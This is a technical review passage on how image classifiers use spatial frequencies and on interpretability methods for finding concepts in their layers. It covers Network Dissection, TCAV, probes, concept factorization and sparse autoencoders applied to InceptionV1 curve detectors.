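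Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, object that most claims about a high-frequency bias rest on such intuitive boundaries and ignore how unevenly image energy is spread across frequencies. For each dataset, they divided the spectrum into rings with equal shares of the average energy, using five rings for two datasets of 32-pixel images and ten for two datasets of 160-pixel images. They then removed one ring at a time from the test images and measured the loss of accuracy.

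The results depended mostly on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the third and fourth of the five rings mattered most. On larger photographs of animals and faces, lower rings tended to matter more. Abello and colleagues tested three families of convolutional network, which differed in the size of the losses but hardly in the pattern. They found no clear-cut evidence for or against a high-frequency bias, and suggest that "mid-frequency" describes the results better.

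Their rings have equal energy, but they define a wave's energy as its amplitude. The change to the pixels from removing a wave depends on its amplitude squared. An outer ring contains many weak waves, so removing it changes the pixels less than removing an inner ring of equal energy. They partly correct for this by also dividing each loss of accuracy by the mean squared change in the pixels. On that measure, middle to high frequencies had the largest effect in all four datasets. Rings of equal energy may also contain different amounts of information about the class, which they suggest measuring by training networks on single rings.

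### Frequency channels in people and networks

Subramanian and colleagues compared people with networks by measuring how much noise in each spatial-frequency band their recognition could withstand. Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted 1,100 grey, low-contrast photographs into 16 categories. The team fitted a bell-shaped curve, which they call the observer's channel, to the noise thresholds. The bandwidth is the curve's width at half its height.

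The human channel was 1.00 octave wide, about the same as in earlier experiments with letters and striped patterns. This surprised the team, because photographs contain useful detail of many sizes. The networks' channels ranged from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise that was too coarse or too fine to hinder people still made networks fail.

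Networks with narrower channels tended to have a higher shape bias on cue-conflict images. Bandwidth alone accounted for 29 percent of the variance in shape bias between networks. Adding the channel's centre and peak sensitivity raised this to 51 percent. This is a correlation across networks that also differ in size, training data and architecture. Subramanian and colleagues say that more experiments are needed to test whether the relationship is causal. Adversarial training widened the channel further, although it made networks more robust to the attacks it was designed for.

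Changing the input of a trained network gives more direct evidence. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred images before passing them to a large CLIP model. The model's shape bias was 0.60 without blur and rose steadily as the blur increased. The best blur raised its agreement with people about which images are hard from 0.28 to 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The people had seen the images unblurred for 200 milliseconds. The filter that gave the best agreement roughly matched human sensitivity to contrast at such short exposures.

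Because the weights never changed, a higher shape bias can mean only that less texture reaches the network. The gain in agreement with humans is harder to explain this way, but Wolff and colleagues note that a model must roughly match human accuracy to reach the highest possible agreement. Blur may help partly by bringing the model's accuracy closer to people's.

### Frequency shortcuts

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that is enough for a network to recognise a class. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) looks for these shortcuts in ten ImageNet classes by ranking frequencies and keeping the top 5 percent. Some of the shortcuts it describes involve texture and others involve shape. The network relied mainly on stripes to recognise zebras. Mixing an image of zebra-patterned cloth with one of a horse raised the network's confidence in "zebra".

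This method scores each frequency by how much harm removing it does, so it can miss frequencies that matter only in combination. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) searched for whole sets instead in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*. They divided the spectrum into large squares, sampled many random combinations containing 60 percent of them, and kept the combinations that gave the lowest loss for a class. They then repeated this with smaller squares inside the best combinations. After six rounds, about 5 percent (0.6⁶) of the frequencies remained. On the ten-class set, the search found strong shortcuts for six classes, compared with two for the older method.

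They then applied the search to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers. The most extreme case was the class "window screen". An 18-layer ResNet recognised 66 percent of the window screen images when they were unfiltered, and 94 percent after the filter removed about 95 percent of the frequencies.

That comparison needs care because the score counts only how often the network recognises images of the class. Keeping only a few frequencies tends to turn any picture into a pattern of stripes or mesh. If the network also labels filtered photographs of dogs "window screen", the filter may be creating evidence for the class as well as isolating it. False positives therefore matter, and the 2023 study reports them alongside correct answers.

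Classes with shortcuts did better than other classes on a fresh set of ImageNet photographs and on corrupted ones, which mostly preserve texture, but worse on paintings, cartoons and toys, where the familiar texture is missing. The network with the most shortcut classes, a hybrid of convolution and attention, was also more accurate on corrupted images than a ResNet-50 with similar accuracy on ordinary images (57.7 against 48.9 percent). Even when a frequency is sufficient for recognising a class, the network may have learned to use other evidence too.

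In fields where texture matters most, networks may use low frequencies as a shortcut. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined images of subjects such as bowel tissue, fabrics and ground surfaces. Networks trained on the full images depended mostly on a few of the lowest-frequency components, which the team associates with shading and camera effects. Removing some of these components from both training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10 percent, compared with 0.6 percent on CIFAR-10. The finer detail was more informative, but the networks had not learned to use it fully while the coarse components were present.

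### Image statistics and weight decay

*Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues, 2022) offers a mathematical explanation of why sensitivity depends on the training images. It begins with a convolutional network without the step that sets negative values to zero, so every layer is linear. By the convolution theorem, sliding a set of weights over an image is equivalent to multiplying each wave by its own factor. Stacking layers multiplies these factors together, so the whole network reduces to a list of multipliers that gives each wave's influence on the output.

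Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. In the simplest case, with one layer and one output, the multiplier for a wave becomes

v = v₀ · τ / (τ + λ)

where v₀ is the multiplier that would fit the data best without a penalty, τ is how much the wave's strength varies across the training images, and λ is the strength of the weight decay. With λ = 1, a wave with τ = 9 keeps 90 percent of its multiplier, and one with τ = 1/9 keeps 10 percent. Waves that vary little need large weights to affect the answer, and the penalty makes large weights costly.

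In natural photographs, τ falls steeply as frequency rises, so the theory predicts that networks will be most sensitive to low frequencies. It also predicts that this sensitivity will match the image statistics more closely with more weight decay or more layers. For L layers, the penalty acts on each multiplier roughly as |v|^(2/L), which pushes weak multipliers towards zero more strongly as L grows.

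To test this, Godfrey and colleagues trained ordinary nonlinear networks on photographs and on high-pass versions of them. They measured sensitivity with the gradient, which shows how much the output changes with a tiny change in each pixel. In several kinds of network, sensitivity moved towards the frequencies common in the training images, and stronger weight decay made the match closer. The predictions could fail in networks with shortcut connections, such as ResNets, and under a training method that uses no labels. Networks trained on high-pass images also remained sensitive to the lowest frequencies, which those images lacked.

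Krishnamachari and colleagues also used gradients, and found that ResNet-50 was most sensitive to high frequencies after standard training on CIFAR-10. This seems to contradict the theory, but the two teams summarise gradients differently. Godfrey and colleagues average over all waves of a given frequency, whereas Krishnamachari and colleagues add up their power. There are about three times as many waves at 15 cycles per image as at 5, so adding up power would make a network that is equally sensitive to every wave look biased towards high frequencies. This can't be the whole explanation, because by the same measure, networks trained on photographs of house numbers were more sensitive to low frequencies. The theory may also fail for networks with shortcut connections, such as ResNet-50.

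### Spectral bias

"Spectral bias" usually means the tendency of networks to fit the slowly varying parts of a function first. It concerns response frequency, which is how rapidly a network's output varies as its input changes. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021), a study of networks that generate images, distinguishes this from image frequency, which is spatial frequency.

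Image frequency can be high when response frequency is low, and vice versa. If a network's output rises steadily with the contrast of very fine stripes, the image frequency is high but the response frequency is low, because the output changes smoothly. If another network switches between "yes" and "no" many times as a plain grey image grows brighter, its response frequency is high, although the image contains no stripes. A bias towards smooth functions therefore doesn't imply a preference for blurred images.

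Networks may also learn coarse image content first. Wang and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network could correctly classify about 40 percent of heavily low-pass-filtered training images after one epoch. They attribute this to the human-assigned labels, which low frequencies predict more reliably than high ones. When they shuffled the labels, the network barely learned to classify the filtered images.

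### Frequencies in gradient maps

Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, compared more than 150 networks using attribution maps, which show how important each pixel is to an answer. They took the Fourier transform of each map and computed

Λ = Σ_ω ω · E(ω)

where E(ω) is the share of the map's energy at frequency ω. Λ is thus the average frequency of the map. It was lower in networks with higher ImageNet accuracy, and lower in transformers than in convolutional networks of equal accuracy. Garity and colleagues conclude that better models rely more on low-frequency features.

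The methods they used are all based on gradients, and a network's architecture can put high frequencies into a gradient map. For example, a window 3 pixels wide that moves along a row 2 pixels at a time (a stride of 2) covers pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and so on. Away from the ends, each odd pixel lies in two windows and each even pixel in one. If all the weights are 1 and every window contributes equally to the output, the gradient along the row is 2, 1, 2, 1. This is the fastest alternation a row of pixels can hold, even though the weights contain no fine pattern.

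Later strides add lower-frequency patterns, which repeat every 4 or 8 pixels. Max pooling passes the whole gradient to one position in each block and none to the others. This produces isolated spikes with energy at many frequencies. A transformer with 16-pixel patches can produce a grid that repeats every 16 pixels, or 14 times across a 224-pixel image.

These patterns correctly describe how the network responds to tiny changes in pixels, so they belong in a measure of sensitivity, but they don't show that the network has learned to recognise fine detail. Godfrey and colleagues provide a check by measuring untrained networks with random weights. Most were about equally sensitive to all frequencies, but their ResNets and some other deep networks were not. Part of the difference that Garity and colleagues found between convolutional networks and transformers could likewise come from striding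 and pooling.

A map's spatial frequency can also differ from that of the features it marks. A network that recognised a leopard by fine spots all over its body could produce a smooth map, because the whole body would be important. One that relied on a few small blurred patches could produce an uneven map with more high-frequency energy. Filtering the images themselves would better test whether accurate models need less fine detail.

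Garity and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on gradients. They combined the phases of one photograph with the amplitudes of another and checked whether the network's answer followed the phases, as people's answers mostly do. More accurate models followed the phases more often, but the best reached only about half human performance. This supports the view that better models depend more on how waves line up, but it doesn't show which frequencies they use.

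### Frequencies in neighbouring regions

Band tests change a frequency range across the whole image. Suppose a unit responds to fine detail on the left and a smooth surface on the right. A low-pass filter that removes the detail would silence the unit, but it would also weaken units that detect fur, small print and sharp outlines, so the loss of accuracy would combine all these effects. Adding fine noise everywhere would strengthen the band that the unit needs, but it could still silence the unit because both sides would then contain fine detail.

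Rotating the image by 180 degrees, which leaves every amplitude unchanged, would also silence the unit and activate one that responds to fine detail on the right. A network with such units could therefore have the same bandwidth and the same losses under filtering as one that only measures the amount of fine detail at each place. To tell the two networks apart, an experimenter has to blur one side of a small region at a time and record individual units' responses.

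## Testing a network for concepts that people define in advance

Recording one unit's responses to controlled images is slow, and a layer may have hundreds of units. It is faster to choose some concepts, collect labelled examples of each and have a program search the network for matches. Most later work builds on two methods of this kind. Network Dissection compares single units with a fixed list of concepts. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) works with any concept the user has example images of, and estimates whether that concept raises the score of a class. Researchers have mostly used both methods for colours, textures and objects, but they could adapt them to frequency transitions.

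### Matching units to labelled pixels

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues merged five collections of labelled images into one, called Broden. It has labels for 1,197 concepts, including 11 colours, 47 textures, 32 materials and hundreds of parts and objects. Most labels mark individual pixels, but texture labels apply to whole images.

The method runs every image through the network and records each unit's activation map. For each unit, it sets a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in the dataset. It then enlarges the maps to the size of the images, marks the pixels above the threshold and compares them with the pixels that carry a concept's label. The score is intersection over union:

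IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

where M is the set of active pixels and L the set of labelled ones. Suppose a concept's mask covers 100 pixels, the unit's active region covers 80 and they share 60. Together they cover 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5. In practice, the method adds up the intersections and unions over all relevant images before dividing. It gives each unit the label with the highest IoU, and counts the unit as a detector if the IoU is above 0.04.

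An IoU of 0.04 is a better match than it sounds, because the threshold keeps active regions small. If a concept covers 5 percent of all positions and a unit is active at 0.5 percent of positions, all inside the concept, its IoU is only 0.1. If the concept covered more than 12.5 percent, the same unit would fall below the 0.04 cutoff.

IoU penalises labels that are too broad or too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to pets. The label "animal" is too broad, but it has perfect recall (the share of the unit's active images that the label covers). The label "dog" is too narrow, but it has perfect precision (the share of labelled images that activate the unit). Both labels have an IoU below 1.

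### Texture and object detectors by layer

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, compared the automatic labels with people's descriptions of units in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The table counts the units in each convolutional layer whose descriptions other people confirmed. It omits the less common materials and scenes. The last two rows show how often raters accepted texture labels from each source.

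| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units in the layer | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Colour units | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture units | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Part units | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object units | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| People's texture labels accepted | 68% | 81% | 83% | 81% | 96% |
| Automatic texture labels accepted | 26% | 58% | 42% | 54% | 39% |

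Colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and objects are the largest group from the third layer onwards. However, conv4 has more texture units than any other layer.

The automatic labels are least reliable for textures, the features that matter most here. Raters never accepted more than 58 percent of the texture labels. The program labelled one unit "chequered" where people wrote "windows", and another "crosswalk" where people wrote "horizontal lines". Overlap alone can't distinguish a pattern from an object that usually has that pattern.

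The training task also affects which detectors appear. Networks trained without human labels had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors.

### Single units and random directions

Some earlier work had found that random combinations of units look as meaningful as single units. If so, labelling single units would make little sense, because any combination would do as well. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, making each new unit a weighted sum of all the old ones. The rotation lost no information, since the next layer could undo it, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 percent.

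Zhou and colleagues also retrained the later layers on rotated and unrotated activations. Accuracy was 51.7 percent with the rotation and 51.9 percent without it, so a network can perform equally well whether or not its units match concepts.

Single units therefore match concepts better than random directions do, at least for the concepts in Broden, but other directions may match them better still. If a layer stores features in superposition, some features lie along particular combinations of units, and a random rotation would almost never produce those directions.

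### Concept activation vectors

TCAV is a method for finding combinations of activations that correspond to a concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, define a concept by examples, such as a few dozen pictures of striped things. They run these and a set of random pictures through the network, record the activations in one layer, and train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary in activation space and points towards the striped examples.

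The next step is to find out whether moving the activations in this direction would raise the score of a class. If h is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the layer's activations a, the sensitivity for a photograph x is the directional derivative

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

For example, suppose a layer has two units and the direction for "striped" is v = (0.8, 0.6). If the gradient of the zebra score for one zebra photograph is (2, −1), its dot product with v is S = 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, so a small step towards "striped" raises the score. For another photograph, with gradient (0.5, −1), S = 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the step lowers it. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive S. A score near 1 means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for nearly all of them, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

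Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In GoogLeNet, "dotted" scored high for zebras in layer mixed4a but failed this test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important for zebras. Many of these results come from relative vectors, for which the classifier separates stripes from other textures instead of from random pictures, so they show that stripes matter more than those textures.

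The team also tested TCAV in a case where they knew approximately what the right answer was. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them naming the class, and replaced a different proportion of the captions with random words for each network. They used each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to measure how much it relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched the pattern in accuracy. Two similar textures would be a harder test than pictures and printed words, which are easy to tell apart.

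### Dependence on examples and layers

The TCAV score depends on which random pictures the user samples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that a user may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that the variance of the concept activation vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures, and confirm this for concepts such as "striped" and "dotted" in ResNet-50. The variance of the TCAV score may not fall in the same way.

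Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, trace the problem to counting only the sign of each derivative. For a single photograph, they model the estimated sensitivity as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²/N. The probability of a positive sign is then

P(S > 0) = Φ(√N · μ/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ/σ = 0.1, the probability rises from 84 percent with 100 pictures to 99.9 percent with 900. But if the concept has no effect, μ = 0 and the sign remains a coin toss however many pictures the user collects.

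Their remedy replaces each yes-or-no count with Φ(S/τ), where τ is the standard deviation of S due to sampling. A clearly positive derivative counts as nearly 1, and one near zero as about ½. Under their model, a neutral concept's score is still noisy, spread evenly between 0 and 1, but its variance falls from 1/4 to 1/12. They also advise computing one vector from all the examples instead of splitting the examples to compute several vectors and averaging the scores.

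Test results still depend on the layer when more examples are used. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), Nicolson, Schut and colleagues found that classifiers could recognise "striped" with over 96 percent accuracy in every layer of ResNet-50 that they tested. Stripes appeared to raise the scores for "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer, but not in earlier ones. The researchers suggest that the layers represent different components of the concept. *GCAV* (2025) found that every concept it tested scored high for zebras in layer mixed4e of GoogLeNet. Its global vectors make scores more consistent across layers. But if the layers represent different things, the disagreement between them is informative, and making the scores consistent could hide it.

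Many studies use the last layer before the output because it tends to represent more abstract concepts, as *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) notes. That layer would be a poor choice for studying frequency transitions, since high-low frequency detectors appear early, in mixed3a. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also says that shallower layers may represent some concepts better.

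### Entangled concepts

A vector can also represent more than the concept it is named after. Nicolson and colleagues made artificial images of coloured, textured shapes and trained a network on a version in which only triangles could be red. For the class "striped triangles", TCAV gave high scores to "striped", "triangle" and "red". But colour wasn't part of the class definition, and the network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, whatever their colour, so it probably wasn't using red. The score for "red" was high because its vector pointed in a similar direction to the vector for "triangle".

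*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* tries to separate such vectors after training by making them closer to perpendicular. This can help if the network represents the two concepts separately but they often appeared together in the examples. If the network represents red and triangular as one feature, perpendicular vectors would wrongly suggest that it distinguishes them.

Photographs of animals against blurred backgrounds would cause the same trouble for frequency transitions, because the vector could also represent fur or faces.

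### Decodable concepts and concepts that decisions use

A concept is decodable from a layer if a classifier, called a probe, can predict from the layer's activations whether the concept is present. Hermann and colleagues used probes to find shape information in texture-biased networks. A successful probe doesn't show that later layers use the concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can be equally accurate while using different directions, and the network may use none of them. A flexible enough probe can even succeed by fitting noise, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

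TCAV goes further than a probe because its derivative depends on the rest of the network. But the direction still comes from a classifier, and correlations in the example images can distort it. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. None of its training images had an added microscope lens, so it couldn't have learned to rely on the lens. The team then added lenses to the test images, increasingly often to those showing melanoma. The importance a linear probe gave to the lens rose with this correlation, to as much as 12 percent of the total, and scores from two kinds of concept vector stayed high.

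Their alternative, ICON, measures how much of a layer's variation each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome. It assigned the lens less than 1 percent in the last two layers, but when a network had trained on lens images, the lens kept a large share through to the output. When several concepts share variation, ICON assigns it to the strongest one, so it could miss a weaker concept that the network uses. It also measures what a layer contains without changing it.

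Changing a network's activations is a more direct test of whether it uses a concept. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles, then copied the activations at one position from one image into another. In the middle layers, copying an object's activations from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes could barely read the count there. In the final layers, probes on object positions were over 90 percent accurate, but copying had no effect. Probes can therefore miss information that a network uses and find information that it does not use. The pattern held in 20 pairs of images, all with the same network.

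Researchers can also set units to zero. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues removed four of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier. Network Dissection had labelled them as detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 percent, where guessing would give 50. Removing the 20 most important units reduced it to 53.5 percent, but accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 percent. A large loss in one class barely changes the average, which may help explain an earlier finding, discussed in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), that removing units selective for one class did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing others.

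### A concept set for frequency transitions

Broden has no label for the frequency transitions that *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes. Its texture labels cover whole images, so they don't mark boundaries. Its makers also dropped words such as "left" and "top", so a "left front cat leg" counts only as "cat" and "leg". Network Dissection would probably either find no match for a high-low frequency detector or match it to an object whose outline often coincides with a transition.

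Longer labels don't solve this. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) scores logical combinations of concepts, such as one concept "and not" another, but the logic applies to each pixel separately, so the combinations can't express "sharp here and blurred to the right". An open vocabulary, as in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), would help only if someone had a phrase for this transition and a reliable way to mark it in images.

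A researcher could build the missing set from ordinary photographs. The design here is an illustration, not a published experiment. Take a photograph of gravel, make a blurred copy, and combine the two into four images:

- sharp on the left and blurred on the right, which is the concept to test
- blurred on the left and sharp on the right
- sharp on both sides
- blurred on both sides

The mirrored version would also activate a unit that responds to any transition between sharp and blurred, regardless of which side is sharp. The uniformly sharp image would activate a unit that responds to fine detail, and the uniformly blurred image would activate one that responds to smoothness. Using hundreds of different photographs would keep gravel from becoming part of the concept. Blending the halves over a few pixels would avoid a visible seam. Blurring also lowers contrast, so contrast should be restored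 in some of the blurred halves.

For Network Dissection, the concept's mask would be a band along the join, with a separate label for each polarity. The band's width is arbitrary but affects the score. If the band is 16 pixels wide and a unit is active in an 8-pixel strip inside it, the IoU is 0.5, even though the unit is never active outside the band. Comparing the unit's activation across the four images would avoid this problem.

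TCAV can also fail in a less obvious way. It normally treats each channel at each position as a separate number, which for mixed3a gives 28 × 28 × 256 = 200,704 numbers. Suppose a network only measures the amount of fine detail at each position. A classifier could give positive weights to detail on the left and negative weights to detail on the right. It would then perfectly separate an image that is sharper on the left from its mirror image, although no unit responds to the transition between the two sides. Moving the join between them would not prevent this, because the left would still be sharper. Nicolson and colleagues saw a related effect when examples with stripes only on the left produced vectors for "stripes on the left".

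Averaging each channel over all positions before training the classifier would remove this shortcut. In a network that only measures local detail, and with photographs whose texture is similar throughout, the averages would be roughly

a_transition = (a_sharp + a_blurred) / 2

If nothing in the layer responded to the direction of the transition, the mirrored image would have the same averages, and no classifier could tell the two polarities apart. So if a classifier can tell them apart, something in the layer must respond to that direction.

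To test whether a decision uses the transition, a researcher should train a separate vector for each polarity, with the uniform images as the negative examples. An image of an animal in front of a blurred background contains both polarities, because the fine detail is to the right of the animal's left outline and to the left of its right outline. If both polarities raise the animal's score equally, the score's derivative along a vector trained to separate one from the other could be near zero, and TCAV would wrongly suggest that transitions don't matter. The researcher could also check the result without using vectors, by removing the units that respond to transitions and measuring accuracy on animals with sharp and with blurred backgrounds.

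## Extracting concepts from activations without naming them first

Network Dissection and TCAV find only concepts that someone has already thought of, so neither would have discovered high-low frequency detectors. Other methods first break a layer's activations into recurring components, and people then examine the components to see whether they can name them.

### Concepts times strengths

These methods start from a table X. Each row holds the activations for one image, or for one position in an image, and each column belongs to one unit. The program then approximates X as the product of two other tables:

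X ≈ Z D

Each row of the dictionary D is the direction of one concept. Each row of Z lists how strongly every concept is present in the matching row of X.

The methods differ mainly in what they allow in Z and D. K-means clustering assigns each row of X to a single concept. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses perpendicular directions and allows negative strengths. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) allows no negative numbers in either table. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have many more concepts than the layer has units, but it is trained to use only a few of them for each row.

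For example, suppose a layer has two units, with concept A in the direction (1, 0) and concept B in the direction (0.6, 0.8). If an image's activation is (1.2, 1.6), the image contains concept B at strength 2 and no concept A, because (1.2, 1.6) = 2 × (0.6, 0.8). Both units fire, so someone reading them one at a time might conclude that both concepts are present. Projecting the activation onto A's direction would wrongly give 1.2, because of interference from B. If x₁ and x₂ are the activations of the two units, subtracting the interference gives the correct reading for A, which is x₁ − 0.75x₂ = 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.

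If there is also a concept C with the direction (0, 1), the same activation is also 1.2 of A plus 1.6 of C. Both descriptions are exact, so the activation alone isn't enough to tell which one is right. Sparse methods choose B because it needs one concept instead of two, which is a sensible guess only if the network represents few concepts at a time.

### Clustering segments and factorizing crops

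Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), which Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues introduced in 2019, cuts photographs of one class into segments of similar colour and texture at several scales. It then enlarges the segments to the network's input size and clusters them by their activations. One cluster might contain wheels and another patches of road. TCAV then estimates how much each cluster matters to the class.

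Segmentation would make ACE a poor tool for finding frequency transitions. Segments tend to end where one surface meets another, so the fine and smooth sides of a transition would often end up in separate segments. ACE also fills the area around each segment with flat grey, so a segment showing gravel has a frequency transition along its whole outline, whatever was beside it in the photograph. The clusters could therefore miss real transitions and contain artificial ones.

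CRAFT, which Fel, Picard and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses rectangular crops, so a transition inside a crop stays intact. It applies NMF to the crops' activations, which are never negative in a layer that sets negative totals to zero. Suppose three units give (2, 1, 0) for a crop of grass and (0, 1, 2) for a crop of fur. NMF can use these patterns as its two concepts and describe a crop containing both, (2, 2, 2), as one part of each. The perpendicular directions (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1) can reproduce the same numbers, since grass is their sum and fur is their difference, but neither corresponds to anything in the pictures.

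CRAFT then varies the strength of each concept to see which ones affect the class score. If a concept mixes several things, CRAFT can repeat the factorization in an earlier layer. ACE and CRAFT usually analyse one class at a time and extract at most a few dozen concepts, so they are better suited to finding what matters for that class than to cataloguing all the concepts in a layer.

### Sparse autoencoders

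Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a standard SAE. For an activation x, the encoder computes the strengths and the decoder turns them back into an activation:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero, the W's are tables of weights and the b's are constant offsets. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one learned feature. Training minimises the loss

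‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)

where the first term measures the reconstruction error and the second penalises the total strength of the features. In the example with three concepts, both descriptions of (1.2, 1.6) have zero error, but B alone costs 2λ and the combination of A and C costs 2.8λ. Training therefore favours B.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate feature strengths. If only B is active, at strength z, the loss is (2 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, B's estimated strength would be 1.9 instead of 2. TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so a complicated image can use more features than a plain one. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

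Large dictionaries cause other problems. In feature splitting, one concept breaks up into several specialised features. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate where a specialised one does, so a "stripes" feature might not respond to zebras because a "zebra stripes" feature covers them. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to preserve general features by training nested dictionaries, in which the first few features must give a reasonable reconstruction without the rest.

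### Curves and boundaries in InceptionV1

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the five early stages of the network, from conv2d0 to mixed3b. For the training data, Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet image, favoring those with large activations because most positions show background and activate few units strongly. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many features as the activations had units.

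Earlier researchers had found a family of units in mixed3b that respond to curves of different orientations, but no unit responded to some orientations. Gorton drew artificial curves with controlled orientations and radii and measured how each SAE feature responded. Some features closely matched the known units, and others responded to several of the missing orientations, which the network represents in combinations of units.

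The SAEs also split some units into simpler features. Unit 44 in conv2d1, which Olah and colleagues could not categorise, split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and more complex striped patterns. Unit 376 in mixed3b responds to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side. The SAE split it into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one with the same orientation. This split is the most relevant to frequency transitions, because the boundary between fur and a smooth surface is a frequency transition.

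Another unit in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. An SAE split it into a left-curve feature, a right-curve feature and a feature that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the last one was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger penalties. As the penalty increased, the double feature weakened and the single ones strengthened. This fits the suspicion, but it also means that the number of features found in the unit depends on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents all these results as examples from an early report and does not try to show how common they are.

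Gorton's paper doesn't discuss high-low frequency detectors, although one of its SAEs was trained on part of mixed3a, the stage that contains them. That SAE used only the branch with 3-by-3 windows. When Gorton later trained an SAE on all the branches of mixed3b, even the feature most concentrated in the 5-by-5 branch had only about 80 percent of its positive weight there. An SAE trained on a single branch can therefore miss part of a feature.

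In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) trained SAEs on whole layers, but only from mixed4a to mixed4e. The features included colours, dog breeds and animals facing left or right. This study doesn't discuss high-low frequency detectors either, so it is still unknown whether an SAE would keep them whole, split them or find missing orientations.

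### Curve orientation as a single structure

SAE features may also divide things that the network represents together. A curve's orientation can change continuously through a full turn, so the activations for all orientations could form a closed loop. An SAE has to represent the loop with separate directions, each covering part of it. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue that the separate curve features come from this restriction and not from the network.

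Their alternative gives each concept a block of several directions, and turns whole blocks on or off:

x ≈ Σ_g z_g D_g

D_g contains the directions in block g, and z_g contains one number for each direction. For curves, the simplest block has two directions, with z_g = (s cos θ, s sin θ) for a curve of strength s at angle θ. The length of z_g equals the curve's strength s at every angle, and the ratio of its two numbers gives the curve's orientation.

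Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data made by adding together points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. For each shape, the blocks recovered 93 to 97 percent of the variance, compared with 53 percent for a TopK SAE and 99 percent for an ideal method. The data matched the method's assumptions exactly, so the test shows that the method works when they hold.

In InceptionV1, a single block stayed active for curves of every orientation and reconstructed the loop as one connected structure. The team had given the block 16 dimensions, many more than a circle needs. As the angle turns through 360 degrees, a component that completes one cycle accounts for 59 percent of the block's variance, one that completes two cycles accounts for 18 percent, and one that completes three accounts for 12 percent. The two-cycle component has the same value when a curve is rotated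 by 180 degrees, so a unit that reads it would respond to curves facing opposite ways. Fel and colleagues explain some of the units that Olah and colleagues had described in this way.

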